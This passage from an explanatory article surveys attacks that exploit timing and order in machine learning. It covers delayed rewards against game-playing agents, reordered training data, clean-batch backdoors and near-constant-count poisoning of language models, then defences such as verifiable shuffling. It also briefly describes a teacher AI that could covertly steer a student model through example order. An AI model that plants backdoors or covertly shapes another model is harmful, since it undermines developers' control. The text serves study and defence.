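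All three attacks prevented the agent from learning. Its score stayed close to -21 in Pong, which means losing every point, and close to zero in Breakout. Raising the maximum delay from eight steps to 16 made almost no difference because the scores were already near the minimum. If training continued on an agent that already played well, the attacks ruined that agent too, and the simple versions again worked as well as the sophisticated one.

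Steering the agent was harder. The researchers chose situations in which a well-trained agent would move and tried to make the learning agent stay still. Random and fixed delays succeeded no more often than chance. Two attacks that chose rewards deliberately did much better. One predicted how each stored reward would change the agent's network and released one that moved the network closer to the attacker's goal. The other used a rule much like the one in the two-step game, releasing the largest stored reward when the agent favoured staying still and the smallest when it didn't.

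Sarkar and colleagues show the success rates only as curves. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, reports a success rate of 75% in the chosen situations. Even a high rate would not amount to full control, since the attacker wanted the same simple action in all of those situations and didn't care what the agent did elsewhere.

### In sequence but out of step

If each reward carried a secure timestamp, a learner could defend itself by rejecting rewards that arrive out of order. To test this defence, Sarkar and colleagues limited the attacker to reward shifting, which means delaying or dropping rewards without changing their order. The agent still scored about -20 in Pong, and its Breakout score was far below normal. Random shifting did severe damage, and the learned attack did more. A version aimed at particular actions also did better than random shifting.

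The check fails because it compares the rewards with one another instead of with the actions. Suppose four actions earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and every reward arrives one step late. The second action then gets a 1, the third a 0 and the fourth a 1. The timestamps are still in order, but each of these actions has received the reward of the action before it.

Unlike most of the order effects described so far, this attack gives the learner false information, because it pairs a genuine reward with the wrong action. It resembles swapping the scores between strategies in GPT-6 Astra's history, not reordering whole records.

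Experiments on self-driving cars show the same distinction. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, delayed genuine camera images and genuine scans from a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. When both were five frames late, so they still matched each other, a standard measure of accuracy in tracking other cars fell by only 1.4%. When the delays varied randomly and separately for each sensor, by up to five frames, the measure fell by 60.5%.

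### What each attacker needs

| | Heart monitor | Game-playing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Must control | The order of the beats before the target | When each reward reaches the learner |
| Must read | Classifier scores, diagnoses and the monitor's settings | Nothing for random delays; the learner's network and recent experience for the strongest attack |
| Must know in advance | Which beat to hide | Nothing |

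The attacker rearranges the heart monitor's beats before the target arrives, so they must already know that the target will be a ventricular beat that the classifier misses. This is easy with a recording but not with a live patient. Someone attacking a live monitor might instead delay the feedback on every miss to keep the ventricular threshold low until a suitable beat arrived, but Vashagh and Vashagh didn't test this.

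The feedback in the study also arrives implausibly fast. At 75 beats per minute, four beats take about three seconds, which is hardly enough time for a doctor to confirm a diagnosis. If feedback took 24 beats or more, about 19 seconds, none of the feedback on the 24 rearranged beats would arrive in time to affect the target, and the attack would have no effect. The attacker would have to rearrange earlier beats, and so predict the target even further ahead.

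Sabotaging the game-playing agent takes much less access than steering it. An attacker can sabotage it with random delays, without reading anything or knowing what the agent is doing, so a software fault could produce the same result. The strongest steering attack assumes that someone has taken over the scheduler, the software that decides which computation runs next, and can read the learner's memory. Sarkar and colleagues argue that this is realistic for robots running ROS 2, a popular robotics framework with few built-in security checks, where an intruder could replace the scheduler. They also consider reading memory much easier than changing it, which is why the attacker might use delays instead.

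Attackers have limited opportunities to delay rewards, though. In an Atari game, the reward comes straight from the game, so the attack makes more sense against a robot that has to calculate its own reward, such as a car that learns to stay in its lane and judges its position from camera images. The attack also works only while the agent is learning, because an agent that no longer updates its network after training has no rewards to delay.

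An attacker can sometimes delay messages without breaking into a system. In *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026) held back encrypted commands to electrical equipment in a laboratory for almost 48 hours, and the equipment still carried them out. They did this from the network path without decrypting anything, though they assumed that an attacker could recognize the right messages from their size and timing. An attacker in this position could delay the game-playing agent's rewards without reading them, but would have trouble telling which heartbeats the monitor had missed. Common encrypted connections also number their messages internally, so an outsider can delay the whole stream but can't swap two messages within it.

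### Timestamps as a defence

Vashagh and Vashagh suggest three defences for the monitor: authenticating timestamps, rejecting stale feedback, and limiting unusually large changes to the threshold. They tested none of them, and the last two could backfire. The attack keeps the feedback on a miss from arriving in time, so a monitor that rejected stale feedback would never raise its threshold, which would help the attacker. Misses raise the threshold by 0.072 and covered cases lower it by only 0.008, so a limit on changes set between those amounts would weaken only the increases that protect ventricular beats.

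Timestamps are more promising, since the monitor could use them to restore the beats' natural order. But as with the search agents, sorting can't supply information that hasn't arrived. The monitor would also need to detect the gap, for example by numbering the beats, and then either wait or temporarily keep the ventricular class in its sets. Keeping the class would cause more false alarms.

For the game-playing agent, the label on a reward should identify the action that earned it. The learner can then store each action until its reward arrives. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) uses this kind of storage to match actions with rewards that arrive a known number of steps late. Matching would stop an attacker from moving a reward to another action, but not from withholding it. If the attacker suppressed every good reward for pressing left, the learner would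 see only the bad ones. If rewards were numbered, the learner could at least tell that some were missing.

A timestamp is also only as reliable as the clock that produces it. On a test network, Shahriar and colleagues added a small computer that advertised itself as the best available clock, and the camera and lidar computers adopted its time. By repeatedly setting this clock back a fifth of a second, they made the system pair images with scans from different moments, although the timestamps seemed to match. The researchers recommend signed timestamps from secure hardware, sequence numbers and several independent sources of time. *SoK* (2025), a review of the trustworthiness of digital clocks, concludes that delay attacks on clocks synchronized over a network can't be ruled out unless the messages are guaranteed to take the shortest path.

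Shahriar and colleagues also built a detector that looks for mismatches between camera and lidar data. It scored an attacked sample as more suspicious than a normal one 97% to 99% of the time when the delay was constant, but only 88% to 92% of the time when the delay was random. Random delays are harder to tell apart from ordinary timing errors because they sometimes leave the sensors briefly synchronized.

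### Learning despite delays

Another approach is to make the learning method tolerate delays. *Delay-Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranging-Free Channel Access under Mobility* (Ye, Ye and Fu, 2026) does this for underwater vehicles that communicate by sound. Sound travels so slowly that a vehicle takes several more actions before it learns whether a transmission succeeded. The paper's method credits each action with the rewards from a series of steps long enough to include the longest possible delay.

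In the two-step game, this means adding up the rewards from both steps before updating the first estimate. Pressing left earns 0 and then the late 1, for a total of 1, while pressing right earns a total of 0. The agent can again learn that left is better without information about the delay. Unrelated rewards in the series add noise, but Ye and colleagues proved that they don't change which action is best if they don't depend on the action.

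With stationary vehicles, the method came within 0.2% to 5.7% of the performance of a learner that knew every delay exactly. Without the multi-step rewards, its performance fell to the level of ordinary deep Q-learning. When the maximum one-way delay was four steps, a series of nine steps was enough, and a series of 15 slowed learning.

This method might also weaken a reward-shuffling attack, since changing the order of rewards within a series barely changes their total. It wouldn't help against dropped rewards, or against an attacker who moves good rewards into or out of the series depending on the action, because the other rewards would then depend on the action. Nobody seems to have tested the method against an attacker.

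Other methods deal with messages that arrive in the wrong order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) has the agent use an observation only after all the earlier ones have arrived. This restores the original order, but someone who blocks one observation can stall the agent. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025), Wikman, Proutiere and Broman avoid the wait by having the agent send a robot a table of actions, with a row for each possible delay. The robot uses the row that matches the actual delay and discards any table that arrives after a newer one.

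In simulated walking and running tasks, some with delays recorded from a real WiFi network, this method outperformed earlier ones in all but one case. The robot timestamps each observation it sends and uses the same clock to measure the delay when the reply returns. There would therefore be no shared time to corrupt with a false clock like the one in the self-driving experiment. But an attacker on the network could still hold back a table until a newer one had arrived, and the robot would discard the delayed table.

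## The order of training data

Delaying a game-playing agent's rewards disrupts its training because the rewards become associated with the wrong actions. Order also affects training when every example keeps its correct label. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples and calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with the next batch. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and the training software normally shuffles the examples before each epoch.

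### Why gradient steps do not commute

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0. Example A has the loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1, and example B has the loss $(\theta+1)^2$, which is lowest at -1. Their gradients are $\theta-1$ and $2(\theta+1)$. The step size, also called the learning rate, is 0.1.

- With A first, the gradient is -1, so $\theta$ rises to 0.1. B's gradient at that point is 2.2, so $\theta$ falls by 0.22 and ends at -0.12.
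- With B first, the gradient is 2, so $\theta$ falls to -0.2. A's gradient at that point is -1.2, so $\theta$ rises by 0.12 and ends at -0.08.

The results differ because each step moves the parameter to a place where the other example has a different gradient. If the program calculated both gradients at 0 and then added the steps, it would reach -0.1 in either order.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the result of $N$ steps as

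$$\theta_{N+1}\approx\theta_1-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j+\eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}h_j\,g_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g_j$ is the gradient of batch $j$ at the starting point, and $h_j$ is its curvature, the rate at which that gradient changes as $\theta$ changes. The first sum is the same in any order. The second multiplies each batch's curvature by the gradients of the batches before it, so it depends on which batches those are.

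In the example, the curvature is 1 for A and 2 for B. With A first, the last term is $0.01\times2\times(-1)=-0.02$, and with B first it is $0.01\times1\times2=0.02$. Adding these to -0.1 gives exactly -0.12 and -0.08. Longer sequences have additional terms, which are smaller when the steps are small.

Halving the step size shrinks the gap between the two results from 0.04 to 0.01, because the term contains $\eta^2$. The gap also depends on how much the examples conflict. If both losses were lowest at the same value of $\theta$, the order would make no difference. Similarly, the belief-adjustment model predicts order effects only when the evidence is mixed.

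### Sabotage by reordering

Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this order-dependent term. Their attacker controls software or storage that supplies the training data, but can't see the model. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data on unchanged, keeps a copy, and uses it to train a surrogate, a smaller model that stands in for the real one. After that, the attacker sorts the data by the surrogate's loss. Calculating the term directly would take too long, so the attacker uses the loss instead, because examples with large errors usually have large gradients.

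The attacker can reorder whole batches or reshuffle individual examples across batches. The researchers tried both methods with four arrangements: rising loss, falling loss, and two that alternate between high and low loss. The table gives test accuracy for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, and for AG News, a collection of news articles. Each range covers the four arrangements, with 32 examples per batch.

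| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Same batches reordered every epoch | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| New batches each epoch, then reordered | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Same examples reshuffled every epoch | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering batches barely affected accuracy on the news articles. On the images, it seriously reduced accuracy only when the attacker kept replaying the batches from the first epoch, with the same random crops and rotations. The network then classified more than 99% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, compared with 95.5% in normal training, which suggests that it had memorized them. Replaying those same batches in random order would show how much of the 12-point loss in accuracy came from the order itself. When the software drew new batches each epoch,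 reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 points, and results on the image tasks varied by 1 to 3 points anyway.

Reshuffling does more damage because it makes the batches less alike. A random batch of 32 images mixes easy and hard ones, so the average gradient varies less than a fifth as much between batches as the gradient varies between single images (a factor of $1/\sqrt{32}$). Sorting the images by difficulty puts the easiest in one batch and the hardest in another, so the average gradient varies much more between batches.

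The figure of 26% to 31% for CIFAR-10 is the best accuracy the network reached, and it came in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only copying the data. In most later epochs, accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. A developer would notice such a failure immediately, but a brief attack would be harder to spot. When the researchers reordered batches by increasing loss during the tenth epoch only, accuracy was still 3 percentage points lower at epoch 100.

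A later theoretical paper, *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022), analyses how fast training converges when an attacker chooses every shuffle, and offers the result as an explanation of the reshuffling attacks. It also notes that these attacks are possible because most training software never checks that the order it receives is random.

These attacks sabotage the model without steering it toward a particular answer.

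### Clean examples that imitate altered ones

Shumailov and colleagues steered the model by planting a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a pattern printed over an image. Attackers usually add the trigger to some training images and label them with the class they want the model to output. But these images affect the network only through their gradients, so clean images with a similar average gradient should have a similar effect.

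Suppose an altered image has a gradient of 0.6 in a model with one parameter. Two clean images with gradients of 1 and 0.2 average 0.6, so a batch of those two changes the parameter by the same amount. A real network has millions of parameters, and the attacker has to approximately match the gradient for all of them. This can be impossible. For example, if every clean image changes the second parameter twice as much as the first, no batch of them can match the gradient of an altered image that changes both equally.

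The researchers calculated the gradient for images with the trigger. They then drew 300 random batches of clean images, picked the batch whose gradient was closest to it, and trained the network on that batch. Most networks learned the backdoor after three to five such batches. The table shows how often a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified test images with a flag-like trigger as the attacker's chosen class.

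| Training | 32 per batch | 64 per batch | 128 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Chosen clean images, using only a surrogate | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| Chosen clean images, with access to the model | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| Images altered with the trigger | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The best success rates, 91% with access to the model and 68% without, came from different batch sizes. They also varied widely depending on the class the attacker chose (standard deviations of 13 and 19 points). Another trigger, made of nine white lines, worked no more than 34% of the time with access and 18% without. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so a normal test would not reveal the backdoor.

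This attack does more than reorder the data. The attacker repeats some examples and leaves others out, so the network learns from a different collection of data. It is closer to filling an agent's news feed with posts from one side than to rearranging a balanced feed. A developer could detect this attack, but not a pure reordering, by counting how often the network receives each example. The 91% result shows that someone can steer a model with genuine, correctly labelled data, but not that order alone would be enough.

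### Later attacks, and the lack of one on a large model

An attacker can also interfere with the timing of the calculations. In asynchronous training, several parallel strands of a program, called threads, update the same parameters without waiting for one another. *Game of Threads* (2020) described a malicious operating system that delays some threads so that they apply gradients calculated from outdated parameters. In the example above, B's gradient is 2 when $\theta$ is 0, but 0 when $\theta$ reaches -1. If the system releases the old gradient at that point, $\theta$ moves to -1.2, past the value where B's loss is lowest. The paper used such delays to lower a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy and to bias it toward a chosen class, without changing the training data.

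The most recent order-only attack had a small effect. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) targets a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the input is negative for every example, the unit receives no gradient and stops learning. The attacker repeatedly picks the example that would leave the smallest sum of weights in one layer and puts these examples at the start of training. The smaller weights should push more inputs below zero. Placing 100 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits this way lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Each figure comes from a single run on a small network, so part of the difference could be chance. Adding 200 artificial images did about ten times as much damage in most cases, even though the software shuffled them in with the rest.

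Nobody seems to have published an attack on a large language model that changes only the order of its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest, though its attack also changed the data itself. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. They wanted it to answer harmful requests only when a trigger phrase followed them. They placed the poisoned examples at the start, at the end, or randomly among the clean ones.

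Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread through the training data. When they came first, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant it at the start, but at the end 20 were too few and 100 were enough. The researchers can't fully explain why more were needed at the end. If the learning rate fell during fine-tuning, even late examples had little effect, because the training steps were too small by then.

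Order strongly affected the outcome, but controlling it would not have helped an attacker here, because ordinary shuffling already worked best for the attack among the three arrangements. Attackers don't need to control the order in larger training runs either. Souly and colleagues also trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents in random positions were enough to plant a backdoor in all of them.

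### When a language model should see its best data

Developers usually train a language model on a broad collection of web text first, then finish with a smaller amount of more valuable material, such as mathematics and code. Whether this is the best order depends on the learning rate, which normally falls during training.

Training, like the running average in the first section, gives more weight to late data when the step size is constant, but can give more weight to early data when the step size falls. For example, if the average moves halfway toward the first item and then 10% of the way toward the second, the first has a weight of 45% and the second 10%.

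*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this in more than 250 training runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already been trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The researchers trained it on another 21 billion tokens, of which a fixed share was mathematical text. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell throughout this stage, the model predicted mathematical text better if the mathematics was mixed with web text earlier on than if it all came at the end. When the learning rate was constant, putting the mathematics at the end worked better. The runs compared used the same total amount of each kind of text and differed only in its timing and the learning rate.

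Results were best when the learning rate stayed high after the mathematical text began and fell only near the end. In all 19 sets of comparisons, the most effective decline took up the last 10% to 40% of the period with mathematical text. A larger model with about 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar reversal when it raised the share of carefully selected data in the last 10% of training. This gave the best score of the four set-ups when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then dropped. When the rate fell gradually throughout training, the extra selected data made the score slightly worse.

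*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) offers a way to find the best position for high-quality data in a training run. The researchers test the trained model on its training data, in the order it received the data. The part of the run with the lowest loss is where the data had the most lasting effect. When they retrained models with high-quality data in different tenths of the run, that position gave the best result. Under some learning-rate schedules, it came well before the end. They can predict how the loss varies over the run in advance, and used this to improve a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens.

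Early data can also make later learning harder. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters ended up worse at predicting English text when they trained first on code, mathematics or other languages than when they started with English.

Someone could use these findings to give one source more influence on a model by moving it to the most effective position in the training data. But the experiments measure how well a model learns a broad kind of text, not whether the order can make it give a particular answer.

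### How much a curriculum helps

Curriculum learning means choosing the order of training examples to help the model learn, usually by starting with easy ones. The evidence for it is mixed. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, using several measures of difficulty to order the problems. Whether it was better to start with easy or hard problems depended on the model and the task.

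*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on the difficulty of the language, in models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters trained from scratch. All the models went through the same phases of learning. Training was less stable with random order in the smaller models, but this difference shrank as model size increased. Sorting by difficulty also grouped texts from the same sources together, so even the differences in the small models may not be due to difficulty.

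The largest gains come from small collections of data. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorted examples by how strongly they influenced a model's learning, instead of by how hard they look to a person. This raised benchmark scores over random order by up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of model and up to 4.6 for another. These figures come from the best of several versions, and the gains may not carry over to models that train on trillions of tokens.

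If training on a curriculum stops before the hardest examples, any improvement may come from the cleaner selection of data as well as from its order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this by taking the data that three curricula had used up to their best point, shuffling it, and training again. The shuffled selection did better than the full collection in random order, so part of the gain came from selection. The ordered selection did better still, which suggests that order helped too. But the researchers chose these curricula because they peaked early, and compared them at their best point, which probably exaggerates the benefit of order.

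A curriculum most clearly helps with a skill that builds up in steps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) gradually increased how many steps ahead a model had to reason without writing anything down. Starting from random parameters, a model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to look 23 steps ahead. When the same model had first trained on ordinary text, it needed about 53 times less computation to reach that point, not counting the earlier training. For a smaller but more heavily trained model, the reduction was about 117 times. The curriculum therefore seems to build on abilities the model already has.

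Another risk arises when one AI model (the teacher) chooses the training data for another (the student). *The Order Is The Message* (2026) warns that if developers reward the teacher for the student's results, the teacher could learn to shape the student through the order of the examples, without anyone intending it. Such an order might also speed up training, so the usual measures would look good. The paper recommends having a separate process shuffle the data. The warning is plausible because timing matters so much in the experiments above, but nobody has yet shown a teacher doing this to a large model.

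### Traces of the order in a finished model

Even a random training order has detectable effects on a large model. Language models remember recent training examples better than early ones, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses this to detect copied models. A company that suspects someone has copied its model can measure the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the original training examples, then check whether later examples tend to have higher probabilities. An independent model should show no such pattern, because the original order was random.

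The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing a relation this strong in an independent model was at most about one in 100 million. The effect on any one example is small and noisy, but clear over many examples.

The order of training data also shows up in a model's internal activity. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on six sets of facts in turn, all about famous people whose names had been replaced with invented ones. Using the model's internal activity, a simple classifier could tell names in the first set from names in the last about 90% of the time. Training for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together didn't fully erase the earlier order, since the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, when guessing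 would give 50%.

These traces show that training order has lasting effects in models much larger than the image classifiers of 2021, but not that it changed any of the models' decisions.

### Verifiable shuffling

Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their training came from. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way for an outside auditor to check it:

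1. The developer calculates a hash of every training example, a short code that changes unpredictably if even one character of the example changes.
2. The developer combines the hashes with a 32-bit number of their choice and hashes the result, which gives a seed.
3. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the order of the data and the model's starting parameters.

The auditor can repeat these steps from the hashes. Changing any example produces an unrelated order, so the developer can't design the data to suit a particular sequence. The developer can still try different 32-bit numbers and keep the order they like best. The 4.3 billion or so possible numbers are enough to put 12 particular examples in any relative order, since 12 examples have about 479 million orders. But 20 examples have about 2.4 billion billion orders, so the developer has no real control over the order of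 a large collection.

The auditor must also confirm that the developer used this order. The auditor can check this with the copies of the model that developers save during training, because each copy should remember the most recent data unusually well. Checking 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as training did. However, the check shows only whether an example belongs to the right segment of training, which was 1,000 steps long in the main experiment. An attacker could rearrange the batches within a segment and still pass, unless the auditor reran that segment.

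Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small additions to the data, including those that plant a backdoor. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning or other online learning, because the developer has to know all the data before calculating the seed. It therefore couldn't have protected the game-playing agent from delayed rewards.

The method is meant to catch a dishonest developer, but an honest one could use the same seed to detect an intruder in its system, as in the 2021 attacks. The training program would compare each batch it receives with the one the seed prescribes. This would catch reordered and substituted batches, unless the intruder also controlled the program making the comparison.

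*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also derives the order from a hash of the data, but uses a cryptographic proof to show that the developer followed it, so the auditor doesn't need to see the data or the model. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer and the auditor use the same random numbers to choose batches, so that the auditor can repeat the training. The method also rounds intermediate results, because different processors would otherwise produce slightly different models from the same sequence of batches.

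A developer can combine verifiable shuffling with a curriculum by publishing the stages in advance and using the seed to shuffle the examples within each stage. The auditor could then confirm that nobody had arranged the individual examples, but the developer would still choose the order of the stages and the learning rate in each.
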